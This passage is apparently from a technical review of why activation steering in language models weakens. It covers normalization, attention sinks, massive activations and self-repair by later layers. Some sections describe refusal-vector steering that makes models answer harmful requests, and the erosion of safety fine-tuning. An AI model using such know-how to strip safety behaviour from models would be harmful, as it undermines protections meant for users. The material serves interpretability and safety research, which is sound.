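*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that steering with sparse autoencoder features became harder towards the end of the model. The researchers chose features linked to refusal and looked for the lowest steering coefficient, up to 20, that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points.

In Gemma-2-2B, 12% of the features failed to reach this threshold at layer 20 and 27% failed at layer 22. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, the failure rate rose from 3% at layer 20 to 46% at layer 36, which is 86% of the way through the model. The failed features could still affect refusal, since a strong push in the opposite direction lowered the refusal rate. They seemed to need a stronger push than the experiment allowed.

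That is what one would expect if a fixed push has less effect as the residual stream grows. Layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B fits this explanation less easily, because the text became incoherent there at most of the strengths tested. Khan and colleagues point out that the typical activation length rises from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, and argue that the same coefficient therefore applied about 2.5 times more force.

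The next block's normalized input depends on the ratio between the push and the activation. That ratio did not change if both grew by a factor of 2.5, and if only the activation grew, the push was relatively weaker and should have done less harm. Length alone therefore does not explain the collapse in either case. The push's closeness to the output could matter more, because only two layers remain to adapt the rest of the computation to it.

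The comparison across layers is also imprecise because each layer has its own set of features. The experiment counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a check, this method missed more than 40% of refusals, so some features that apparently failed may have worked.

### Setting strength relative to the activation

A developer can deal with part of the problem by measuring strength as a fraction of the activation's length. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use this rule, where v has length 1:

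h ← h + α‖h‖v

Here α = 0.5 always means a push half as long as the activation, so the experiments could use the same values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, whose activations differ greatly in length. If v is perpendicular to the activation, the normalized component along v at the steered layer is α / √(1 + α²), which is 0.10 for α = 0.1, 0.45 for α = 0.5 and 0.71 for α = 1.

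The rule also helps within a single model, because activation length varies from token to token. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured activation lengths over ten collections of text. The lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but varied much more in Gemma. A fixed push in Gemma is therefore strong for some tokens and weak for others.

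Measuring steering strength relative to the activation's length doesn't remove the ceiling or the dilution. If a steering vector is as long as the activation and the rest of the stream then grows fourfold, the vector's component after normalization still falls from 0.71 to 0.24. Nor does using relative strength make all models equally sensitive. In Bhandari and Wade's data, Mistral and Gemma had nearly the same relative limit, but Qwen's was less than a quarter of theirs.

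### Steering that keeps the length fixed

Since the activation's length doesn't affect the blocks' computation, some researchers treat steering as a change of direction only. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes it as a rotation within a plane, with ordinary vector addition as a special case. In the worked example, strengths of 10, 100 and 1000 turn the activation by about 6, 45 and 84 degrees, and no strength can turn it by more than 90. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) gives the usual procedure, which is to normalize the activation, rotate it, and scale it back to its original length.

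This makes sense only if length carries no information about the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva checked this in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of texts about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from the whole activation, from its direction alone, or from its length alone. The classifiers that used only direction did about as well as those that used the whole activation, while those that used only length did little better than guessing.

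Adding a fixed vector and then rescaling the activation to its original length produced much the same behavior as adding the vector without rescaling. Keeping the length fixed therefore does not, by itself, make steering more stable.

Keeping the activation's length fixed made things worse at high steering strengths. The researchers set a target for the component along v and moved every token to exactly that target, either by rotating the activation at fixed length or by adding as much of v as necessary and letting the activation grow. Both methods point the activation in the same direction, but with a target of 0.7, rotation did more harm to the model's predictions of ordinary text and to its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

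Making the rotated activation 20% longer cut perplexity, another measure of poor prediction, by a factor of about 1.8. The steered behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths tested.

Because of normalization, the next block receives the same input whether or not the activation is 20% longer. This is hard to reconcile with Aparin and Gaintseva's suggestion that a longer activation has more capacity, so that a strong concept does not displace everything else. The extra length can only matter afterwards, because each later update has a smaller effect on a longer stream, as Figliolia and Millidge describe. A more likely explanation is that the later layers respond badly to a strongly steered activation, and the text improves when their updates have less effect.

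The same result is weak evidence against the idea that later layers push behaviour back. If they did, reducing their weight by a sixth should have made the steering more effective, but it barely improved. However, the reduction was small, and the researchers steered only at one point, three quarters of the way through each model, so they could not have detected opposition in earlier layers.

### No pull towards the old behaviour

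Normalization explains why, when steering is very strong, increasing the strength further has no additional effect and the output becomes unrelated to the prompt. It cannot explain a return to the original behaviour, because it rescales h + αv just as it would an unsteered activation with the same values, without any information about the activation before steering.

When a researcher removes a component instead of adding a vector, the residual stream usually becomes shorter, so normalization scales up whatever remains. This contributes to self-repair and can look like a restoring force, but normalization scales everything that remains by the same factor, including any steering vector, and does not rebuild what the researcher removed.

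The ceiling explains even less about unlearning and safety fine-tuning, because training already compensates for it. If normalization contributes to the loss of safety training, it must do so by affecting later training, for example by changing the size of the weights, rather than by limiting the effect of an added vector.

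## Attention sinks and massive activations

Normalization works on each token separately, so if a steering vector loses its effect because of how tokens exchange information, the cause must be in attention. The main candidate is the attention sink.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes attention sinks, which are usually uninformative first tokens, as a persistent feature of many kinds of transformer. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few fixed coordinates of an activation vector, usually at a sink token. For example, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2026) reports values above 1000 in two coordinates of the first token in Qwen3-235B.

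### How a massive activation produces a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process through Llama and Qwen models. It starts in the MLP of an early layer, the second of 32 in Llama 2 7B. For a few output coordinates, this MLP's output grows with the square of how closely its input lines up with one direction.

The first token lines up with the amplified direction almost regardless of which word it is. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and that map turns it towards that direction. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks sometimes produce them later in a text, because they attend mostly to themselves in some early heads.

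Since layers only add to the residual stream, the huge values stay until a layer near the end adds roughly their negative. Every layer in between normalizes the first token's activation before using it. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, two with the value 1000 and the rest with values around 1. Its root mean square is about 22, so after normalization the two large coordinates are about 45 and the others about 0.045. The small coordinates held whatever distinguished "The" from "Why" as a first word, so attention now receives nearly the same vector whatever the first token is.

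A nearly constant vector gives a nearly constant key. In some heads, the queries of most other tokens align more closely with this key than with the keys of ordinary tokens, so the first token receives a large share of the attention. No sink forms in heads where the queries are not aligned with it.

Attention sinks usually form through massive activations, but they can also form another way. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch and measured the sink ratio, roughly the share of attention heads that put much of their attention on the first token. Extra normalization cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, while the sink ratio fell only from 46% to 42%.

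### What makes them grow during training

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations appear abruptly in a single layer, where the first token's values grow several hundredfold. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7. Attention sinks appear in the next layer. Sun and colleagues mostly agree, though in Qwen2.5-7B they found two layers that write the large values.

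The coordinates that become massive depend on the random seed. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their seed. The runs had none of their three largest coordinates in common.

Their main result concerns weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by a small fraction of its value. Activations typically grow early in training and later decline. When the researchers resumed training near the peak with weight decay off, the typical size of the sink token's coordinates kept rising. With weight decay on, it fell by 11% even at a constant learning rate. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so four times the decay would halve the peak.

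Larger massive activations do not mean stronger sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained without weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the sink ratio fell from 46% to 34%. The extra size adds little because normalization removes almost all of it. In the example, tripling the two large values from 1000 to 3000 leaves them at about 45 after normalization, because they already accounted for almost all of the vector's magnitude.

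Training may produce such large values because they reduce the gradients (training signals) that reach the sink token. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so gradients from all of them flow back through it. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that an RMSNorm layer divides a gradient by roughly the size of the activation it normalized. In the example above, the two large values would make the gradient reaching the first token about 22 times smaller. When Chen, Lin and Yao weakened the gradients concentrated at sinks, the massive activations shrank but the sinks remained.

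This is one of the few known ways that part of the forward pass limits what training can change, so it is relevant to premise 4. But it protects only the processing of one nearly constant token, and it cannot explain reversal, because it resists change equally in both directions.

### What sinks are for

One account is that massive activations act as a bias, a constant that the model adds to its computation. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments that support this. Setting the massive values to zero badly damaged models, but replacing them with their average over many prompts changed almost nothing, so the models depended on the constant and not on any information about the prompt. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has learned parameters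 that absorb attention directly.

Another account is that the sink harmlessly absorbs surplus attention, because a head's attention weights must sum to one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tested this with a small task that requires a head to compute something only at a trigger token. At every other token, a model with ordinary softmax attention put nearly all its attention on the first token. The same model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, solved the task about as well without a sink.

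Sinks may also limit how much attention mixes tokens. Many small attention weights can blend a little of every token into every other, and over dozens of layers this would make the tokens' representations too alike. Attention to the sink stays out of this blend. *Contribution Weights* (2026) suggests that the sink also cancels part of the blend, because its value vector can point partly against the direction that the other tokens share. Setting the sink's value vector to zero shifted the outputs of heads that had contributed little towards that shared direction.

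These accounts are consistent if the sink serves to turn a head off. Sun and colleagues tested that idea by giving the model another way to do this, a gate that scales each head's output depending on the current activation. The sink ratio fell to about 5%, and the model predicted text just as well.

### Could a sink damp a steering vector?

Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the sink and 20% on ordinary tokens, and a developer steers every token at a middle layer by adding a vector of length 10. This hardly changes the sink token's activation, which has a length of about 1,400 in the earlier example. The value vectors of the ordinary tokens all shift by some amount u, so the head's output shifts by 0.2u, whereas it would shift by u without the sink.

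The sink multiplies both the shift and the head's ordinary output by 0.2, so the shift is the same fraction of the output as before. The steering vector also remains in each token's own residual stream, which attention weights do not scale. A sink with a constant share of the attention therefore does not weaken steering more than anything else the head carries.

A sink would oppose steering in particular only if it took a larger share of attention when the developer steers. This is possible in principle. Steering changes tokens' queries, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that it also changes a token's key, which affects how much attention the token receives, and its value, which affects what the token passes on. If such shifts in attention cancelled much of the steering, preventing them should make steering stronger.

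### Refusal steering with frozen attention

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) ran an experiment that tests this, although they designed it to find which parts of a model carry the effect of steering. They built refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Subtracting the vector made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

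They then froze the attention patterns. For each new token, they ran the model without steering and saved all its attention weights, then ran it again with steering but forced every head to use the saved weights. Steering could still change the information passed between tokens, but not which tokens each head attended to.

Freezing the attention patterns reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average, with a range of 3% to 15% across the three models and two sets of prompts. The models answered between 80% and 85% of harmful requests with ordinary steering, and between 70% and 74% with frozen attention. Freezing the value vectors instead, so that steering could change where heads attended but not the information they read there, reduced the effect by 64%. Removing the steering vector from the input of every MLP reduced it by 45%.

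Mapping the model's connections supported the same conclusion. About 10% of the connections after the steered layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect, and almost none of the most important ones led into queries or keys.

These results count against sinks as the main obstacle to refusal steering. Freezing the attention made steering slightly less effective, so the changes in attention helped steering on balance. If steering had weakened itself by driving attention into the sink, freezing the attention would have made it more effective.

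The experiment left the sink in place with its usual share of attention, so it cannot show how a model without a sink would respond. It also tested only one behaviour, which is easy to steer, at one layer per model. When steering already gets answers to more than 80% of harmful requests, there are few failures that a stabilizer could explain. Running the same test on a behaviour that is hard to steer would be more informative.

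### When steering draws attention away from important tokens

Attention matters much more when a developer steers the queries themselves. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this method, which adds a vector r to every query in a head and leaves the residual stream alone. The score that decides how much attention token j receives then changes by

λ (r · kⱼ) / √d′

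where kⱼ is the token's key, d′ is the length of the key, and λ is the steering strength (unrelated to the λ of weight decay). If this amount were the same for every token, softmax would cancel it. Steering therefore works only by favouring some tokens over others.

If two tokens have attention scores of 3 and 1, softmax gives them 88% and 12% of the attention. If steering lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 1, each gets 50%. If the first token was the price in a maths problem, the model may now miss it. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a model steered towards seeking power said that a question didn't give the cost of a pizza, although it did.

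The paper that introduced SKOP divided each head's tokens into a focus set, the smallest set that receives 80% of the attention, and a tail containing the rest. In contexts of about 250 tokens, the focus set had fewer than 30. Steering often moved attention from the focus set to the tail, especially at higher strengths. To counter this, SKOP uses a projection to remove the parts of the steering vector that shift attention between the two sets, while still allowing attention to move within each set. It applies only to the 20% of heads most at risk.

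The projection kept more than 95% of the steering effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary query steering cut accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 75.2% to 22.5%. Adding the projection raised accuracy to 66.6% and barely changed the power-seeking score, which went from 2.55 to 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 4. Blocking nearly all shifts in attention, by contrast, largely removed the steering effect, as expected for a method that acts only through attention weights. This is why the frozen-attention result for refusal does not carry over to query steering.

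In short contexts, the shift in attention mainly damaged the model's other abilities. A stabilizer would weaken the wanted behaviour, and the shift did little of that. The damage still matters for durability because it limits how strongly a developer can intervene.

Longer contexts are a partial exception, because there the intended effect of steering itself faded, and protecting attention preserved much of it. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks. As the context grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, compliance fell from 88.5% to 36.4% with ordinary query steering, but only from 84.6% to 71.6% with the projection.

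Even this is not evidence that sinks are involved. By definition, the focus set normally includes any token that receives a large share of the attention, so the projection protects attention to the sink as well as to the price of the pizza. The harmful shift was towards the tail, the tokens that had received little attention.

### Do massive activations make a model resist change?

Fahradyan and colleagues' November 2026 study comes closest to treating massive activations as a stabilizer. They measured adversarial robustness, which is whether a model's prediction stays the same after a tiny change to its input, chosen by an algorithm to disrupt the prediction as much as possible. In language models, they changed the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They did not test steering vectors.

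Massive activations and robustness both increased as Pythia models trained. Setting the six largest activations in Pythia-160M to zero cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 6.6% to 1.0%, while zeroing six random ones cut it only to 6.1%. But removing the largest activations also halved the model's ordinary accuracy, from 41% to 21%, so the loss of robustness may be due to general damage to the model.

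In the proposed mechanism, a massive activation pushes an MLP neuron's input far from the point where the neuron switches on or off, so a small change elsewhere does not flip it. The mathematical argument leaves out attention and normalization, and it does not imply damping. If no neuron flips, the MLP acts as a fixed linear map, so its output changes in proportion to the change in its input, and the change may shrink or grow. The results therefore lend some support to premise 1 but leave premise 2 untested for steering, where the pushes are much larger and developers choose their direction for a different purpose.

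Large values might also affect steering through normalization. Qiu and colleagues found that models have "residual sinks", coordinates with unusually large values at almost every token. These values increase the root mean square, so normalization shrinks the other coordinates. After normalization, each sink is multiplied by a learned number that is often close to zero (0.004 in one model), which largely removes the large value itself.

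Comparing two cases suggests that this should not count as damping of the steering vector. In the first, an activation whose ordinary content has length 100 receives a perpendicular push of 100, and the total is rescaled to length 1 as before. The second is the same, except that the activation also has a residual sink of 300 in another perpendicular direction.

| | Content before steering | Content after steering | Component along the steering vector |
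|---|---|---|---|
| No residual sink | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Residual sink of 300 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The residual sink shrinks the steering vector, but it also shrinks the content that the next block normally reads without steering. Compared with that normal input, the steered component is 71% as large without the residual sink and 95% with it. Adding the steering vector also shrinks the content much less when the sink is present. A residual sink should therefore weaken the limit that normalization puts on steering, although confirming this would require measuring it in a steered model.

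### Sinks and safety fine-tuning

The closest link between sinks and the durability of safety fine-tuning comes from a defence against harmful training data. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention each head gives the sink when the model reads harmful answers and when it reads refusals. During further training, they penalized heads that gave the sink more attention on the harmful answers than on the refusals. They report that this improved the defence by 6% to 11% on three benchmarks.

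The result shows that attention to sinks can be used to influence what a model learns, but it does not establish that sinks cause the loss of safety training. The penalty requires examples of harmful answers and refusals, and those examples might help even if the penalty were based on a quantity other than sink attention. As the share of harmful data rose from zero to half, the number of heads that favoured the sink on harmful answers rose only from 553 to 580. The paper is also inconsistent about the most direct evidence. In one passage, harmful behaviour rises when the researchers switch off those heads, and in another it falls.

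### Models built without sinks

Nobody appears to have compared steering, or the durability of safety fine-tuning, in matched models with and without sinks, which would be the decisive test. Suitable models have already been trained. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) trained ordinary and gated versions at three sizes, up to 2 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues would suit the test even better, because some of them separate sinks from massive activations while predicting text equally well.

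| Version of the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate on the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Normalized block outputs, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Trained only on predictions late in long texts | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

If sinks damp steering, the gated version and the version trained on long texts should both respond better to steering than the ordinary one at the same text quality. If massive activations damp it, the gated and extra-normalized versions should respond better. The version trained on long texts is a useful check on the gated one, because a gate's output also depends on the current activation, so a steering vector could change it.

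Released models are a poorer choice. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention but still has weak sinks, and it differs from other Qwen models in many other ways.

Comparing a single pair of models would not be enough either. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained the same small model three times on the same data, and the first token received 46%, 9% and 41% of the attention. With one run of each design, an experimenter could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the gate.

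## Compensation by later components after a change

A normalization layer applies the same rule whether or not anyone has intervened. Some attention heads and MLPs change their output when an earlier part of the model changes, which makes them better candidates for a mechanism that counteracts interventions. Researchers found most of them by removing components, whereas steering adds something, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to steering.

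### Direct effect and self-repair

A token's logit is the score the model computes for that token. If the final normalization factor stays fixed, the logit is a sum with one term for each component, such as an attention head or an MLP. A component's direct effect is its term in the sum for the correct next token, which excludes the component's influence through later components.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. If a researcher removes the head and nothing else changes, the correct token's logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This is self-repair:

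self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

The example comes from Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). "Removing" a head here usually means replacing its output with what it produces on unrelated text.

### The hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this compensation after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and removed the whole attention or MLP output of one layer at a time.

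Removing an attention layer often caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the logit of the most probable token. Some late MLPs that normally lower this logit also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. Attention provided much of the compensation after removals in early layers, and MLPs provided almost all of it after a removal at layer 23 of 32.

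Earlier researchers had seen backup heads in GPT-2 and suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused them. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout. It is unclear why a model would learn to compensate for missing attention layers, since nobody removes them in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would favour models that can compensate, but they did not test this.

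### Heads, neurons and normalization

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. It was rarely complete, and it varied too much for a fixed percentage to describe it. After losing the same head, a model might recover almost none of the head's contribution on one token and more than all of it on another, where it predicted better without the head.

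Some of the repair comes from the final normalization rather than from later heads or MLPs. In Pythia-1B, repair occurred even when the removed head was in the last layer, where only the final normalization follows. Components that favour the same token tend to write similar vectors, so removing one usually shortens the residual stream vector, and normalization then scales up the rest. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which a head directly contributes 0.5. If removing the head makes the final normalization scale everything up by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02, or about 9.7, so the logit falls by about 0.3 instead of 0.5.

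Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization contributes around 30%. Their introduction describes this as a share of the self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of each head's direct effect, on the 2% of tokens where that head matters most. They also limited the value for each token to between 0 and 100%, because the raw ratios were too extreme to interpret. They regard the result as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

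A few neurons accounted for much of the remaining compensation. These neurons normally suppress the token that the head promotes, and they suppress it less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons that compensated differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens.

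*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of this compensation in one narrow task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads copy "Mary" from earlier in the sentence, while suppression heads lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. The researchers removed the ten strongest copying heads from GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair. The suppression heads supplied 0.32 of this by subtracting less, other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and normalization accounted for the remaining 0.14 or so.

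### Spare pathways or active correction

Under this formula, redundancy does not count as self-repair, because a parallel pathway whose output stays the same cannot supply any of the missing 0.3. Self-repair therefore shows that something changed in response, although with normalization only a scaling factor changes.

Researchers disagree about what kind of response compensation is. One possibility is that a backup component switches on when the main one fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by removing the main components and then measuring how much more damage removing each other component does. It found the known backup heads in GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task. The paper also argues that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

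Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation doesn't require a mechanism that switches on after the change. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They moved these neurons' values step by step from the normal value (λ = 1) to the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much other parts of the model helped or hindered the correct verdict.

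A backup that switches on should do nothing until the main neurons fall below some level, and then respond. Most parts followed a straight line instead:

contribution = constant + γλ

A part with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the main neurons in the intact model and opposes them less as their signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 logits in the intact model and raised it by about 1.1 after the full swap. Of the 81 parts tested, 68 fitted a sloping line, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion is not typical of the whole model, because the researchers selected parts that write words about truth and falsehood.

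Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure would suggest. One reason is probably that Ahmad and colleagues swapped a value instead of removing it, so the residual stream's norm did not have to shrink.

Counterweights are stabilizers because they reduce the effect of a change, whether or not they were active before it. But the ones that Ahmad and colleagues tracked were weak, restoring only 6% to 11% of the margin that the intervention removed in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral.

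### Layers that oppose their neighbours

Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers also oppose each other in unaltered models. They measured this over about 100,000 tokens of text with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the five model families with the effect, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 for some pairs. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned. The researchers call this opposition between neighbours the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism.

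If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. This effect is modest but not due to chance, since the similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs on different tokens averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

Models learn this behaviour during training. OLMo 7B, which has public checkpoints, showed no sign of it 5% of the way through, but it had appeared by 21%. MLPs make most of the corrections, mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. The researchers considered whether normalization was the cause, since it removes information about the stream's length, so a block might write too much and the next block might then reduce the excess. But the correction persisted in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which also normalize the blocks' outputs.

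The opposition grows almost in proportion to the preceding layer's contribution, at least up to double the normal amount. When the researchers removed that contribution entirely, the next layer's output often pointed the same way as the missing vector, much as in self-repair. Because cosine similarity ignores length, this experiment does not show what fraction of the extra contribution the next layer cancelled.

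Patrawala and colleagues interpret the pattern as "propose and reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses the context to remove the wrong ones. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only the right one. They say they did not test this idea.

They also did not test its application to steering. In the abstract of their 2025 conference paper, Patrawala and colleagues say the findings help explain why steering with features fails "at low magnitude". In the fuller version from September 2026, they say only that steering may need to overcome the correction.

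The explanation could work only for vectors that the next layer cancels almost completely. If the layer cancels only a fifth of the vector, four fifths remain even at low strength, and weak steering should work almost as well as it would without the cancellation. Hahami and colleagues found that added concept vectors fade over the following layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which fits strong cancellation better than weak cancellation, but they didn't trace the fading to this mechanism.

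### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models can also cope with damage to the prompt. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions given to five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained small attention-only models to continue number sequences, using only clean sequences, and then corrupted some of the numbers. The small models often still gave the right answer, so they did not need training on corrupted sequences to do this.

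To find where recovery happens, the researchers ran a corrupted prompt and restored the clean activations at selected tokens. In the first layer of the larger of the small models, which had ten layers, restoring a corrupted token changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. A few layers later, restoring the intact tokens had the larger effect. By the end of the model, almost the whole effect was at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Removing all eight heads in one layer barely affected recovery on average, so no single layer's heads were responsible.

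When the small model succeeded, the activation at its last token kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the clean version at every layer. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the end. This looks less like correction than the word "recovery" suggests, because if later layers were correcting the change, the activations would move away and then come back. In the successful cases they never moved far, probably because the intact numbers already determined the answer.

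Steering at every token leaves the model no intact tokens to draw on. If a developer steers only the tokens of the answer, the prompt stays intact and the model could still get the original information from it. Garg and Beck did not test this, and they describe their subject as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

### From a missing head to an added vector

A mechanism that makes up for a missing component might also weaken an added vector, but this depends on the mechanism.

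| Mechanism | After a removal | After adding a steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Final normalization | The stream usually gets shorter, so what is left counts for more | The stream usually gets longer, so everything else counts for less |
| Suppression head or neuron | It subtracts less from the token it suppresses | It may subtract more, if the vector promotes that token |
| Backup head | It takes over the missing job | It has no missing job to take over, but may do less if the vector already does its job |
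| Parallel pathway | It continues unchanged | It continues to support the old behaviour |

Suppression is the mechanism that applies most readily to steering. If an attention head lowers the score of whichever token the model is about to output, steering towards "ecstatic" could make the head lower the score of "ecstatic". Backup heads are less likely to respond to steering. They compensate for a removed component because the information they need is still in the prompt, but a steering vector usually leaves the original computation in place, so they have nothing to replace.

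Rushing and Nanda took a head's output, scaled it to as much as five times its normal size, and added it to the stream that the same head reads. In GPT-2 Medium, one head's direct effect then fell in proportion to the amount added, while other heads' direct effects rose. Adding a vector that resembles a head's output may therefore weaken or strengthen that head.

Ahmad and colleagues tested an intervention closer to ordinary steering. They applied a trained perturbation throughout each model, which they call a steering vector in one table and describe in the main text as a change to singular values. They compared it with the neuron swap and with both interventions together. Of 31 parts that had been inert or had opposed the correct verdict, 15 began to support that verdict in all three conditions. The same parts can therefore resist very different interventions, but the comparison does not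 show how much larger the perturbation's effect would have been without them.

The content of a change may matter more than its size. In a vision model that combines attention with another design, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing a block with making a meaningless change of the same size in the same place. Compensation depended on what the block had computed. If language models behave similarly, a steering vector unlike anything the model normally produces may provoke little compensation. Later layers can also amplify an added vector. *Reflection Steering* (2026), which measured this on five written maths solutions, notes that edits to the residual stream can persist or grow, and that edits at several layers can accumulate.

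Where compensation does oppose steering, it can help explain why weak steering does less than expected. It is a poor explanation for why stronger steering stops helping, because it grows in proportion to the push and a developer can offset it with a larger α. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the compensation levelled off beyond the full swap, so it became weaker relative to the push as the push grew. In the three models where they checked the verdict closely, pushing up to twice as far as the full swap reversed the verdict on average.

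The decisive test for compensation would add the steering vector while holding the suppression heads and counterweights at their unsteered outputs. Gupta and colleagues used a similar technique to study removals, holding selected heads at their normal output so that the heads could not respond to the removal. They found that these responses protected the answer in Pythia models of every size.

Compensation can also follow changes to the weights. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten copying heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, using deliberately poor settings, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the final margin fell by only 0.54. Nobody had trained the model to correct for this damage, whereas the training in unlearning and safety fine-tuning already takes compensation into account. The experiment also included no later training, so it does not support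 premise 4.

On the Mary-and-John task, compensation shrank as models grew. For a direct loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered slightly more than all of it, while Pythia-12B recovered only about 0.12. The larger model's suppression heads normally subtracted 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the smaller model, so reducing that suppression could restore much less. Gupta and colleagues suspect that small models overshoot the answer in their middle layers and need suppression to correct it, while large models build it up more accurately. They saw the same trend in the OPT model family. If it holds for other tasks, compensation is weakest in the larger models that developers are most likely to use.

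## Plateaus and basins in activation space

Removing a head or adding a vector shows how a model responds to one change. Researchers can also move an activation gradually from one naturally occurring value to another and record the response at every step. In many models, activations in later layers hardly change at first, then change abruptly, as they would if the model corrected small errors but not larger ones.

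### The interpolation experiment

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) compares prompts that differ only in the last word. In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the most probable word after "The house at the end of the street was very" is "quiet". When "in" replaces "very", the most probable next word is "a".

The researchers recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for both prompts. Call these activations A and B. They then ran the first prompt again and replaced that activation with a blend:

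(1 − t)A + tB

As t goes from 0 to 1, the activation moves in a straight line from A to B. At each of 50 steps, the researchers measured how far the activation at the last layer had moved from its starting value. This distance stayed almost flat, jumped, and became almost flat again. It would have risen steadily if the later layers had responded in proportion to each change. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus, regions where small changes barely affect activations in later layers.

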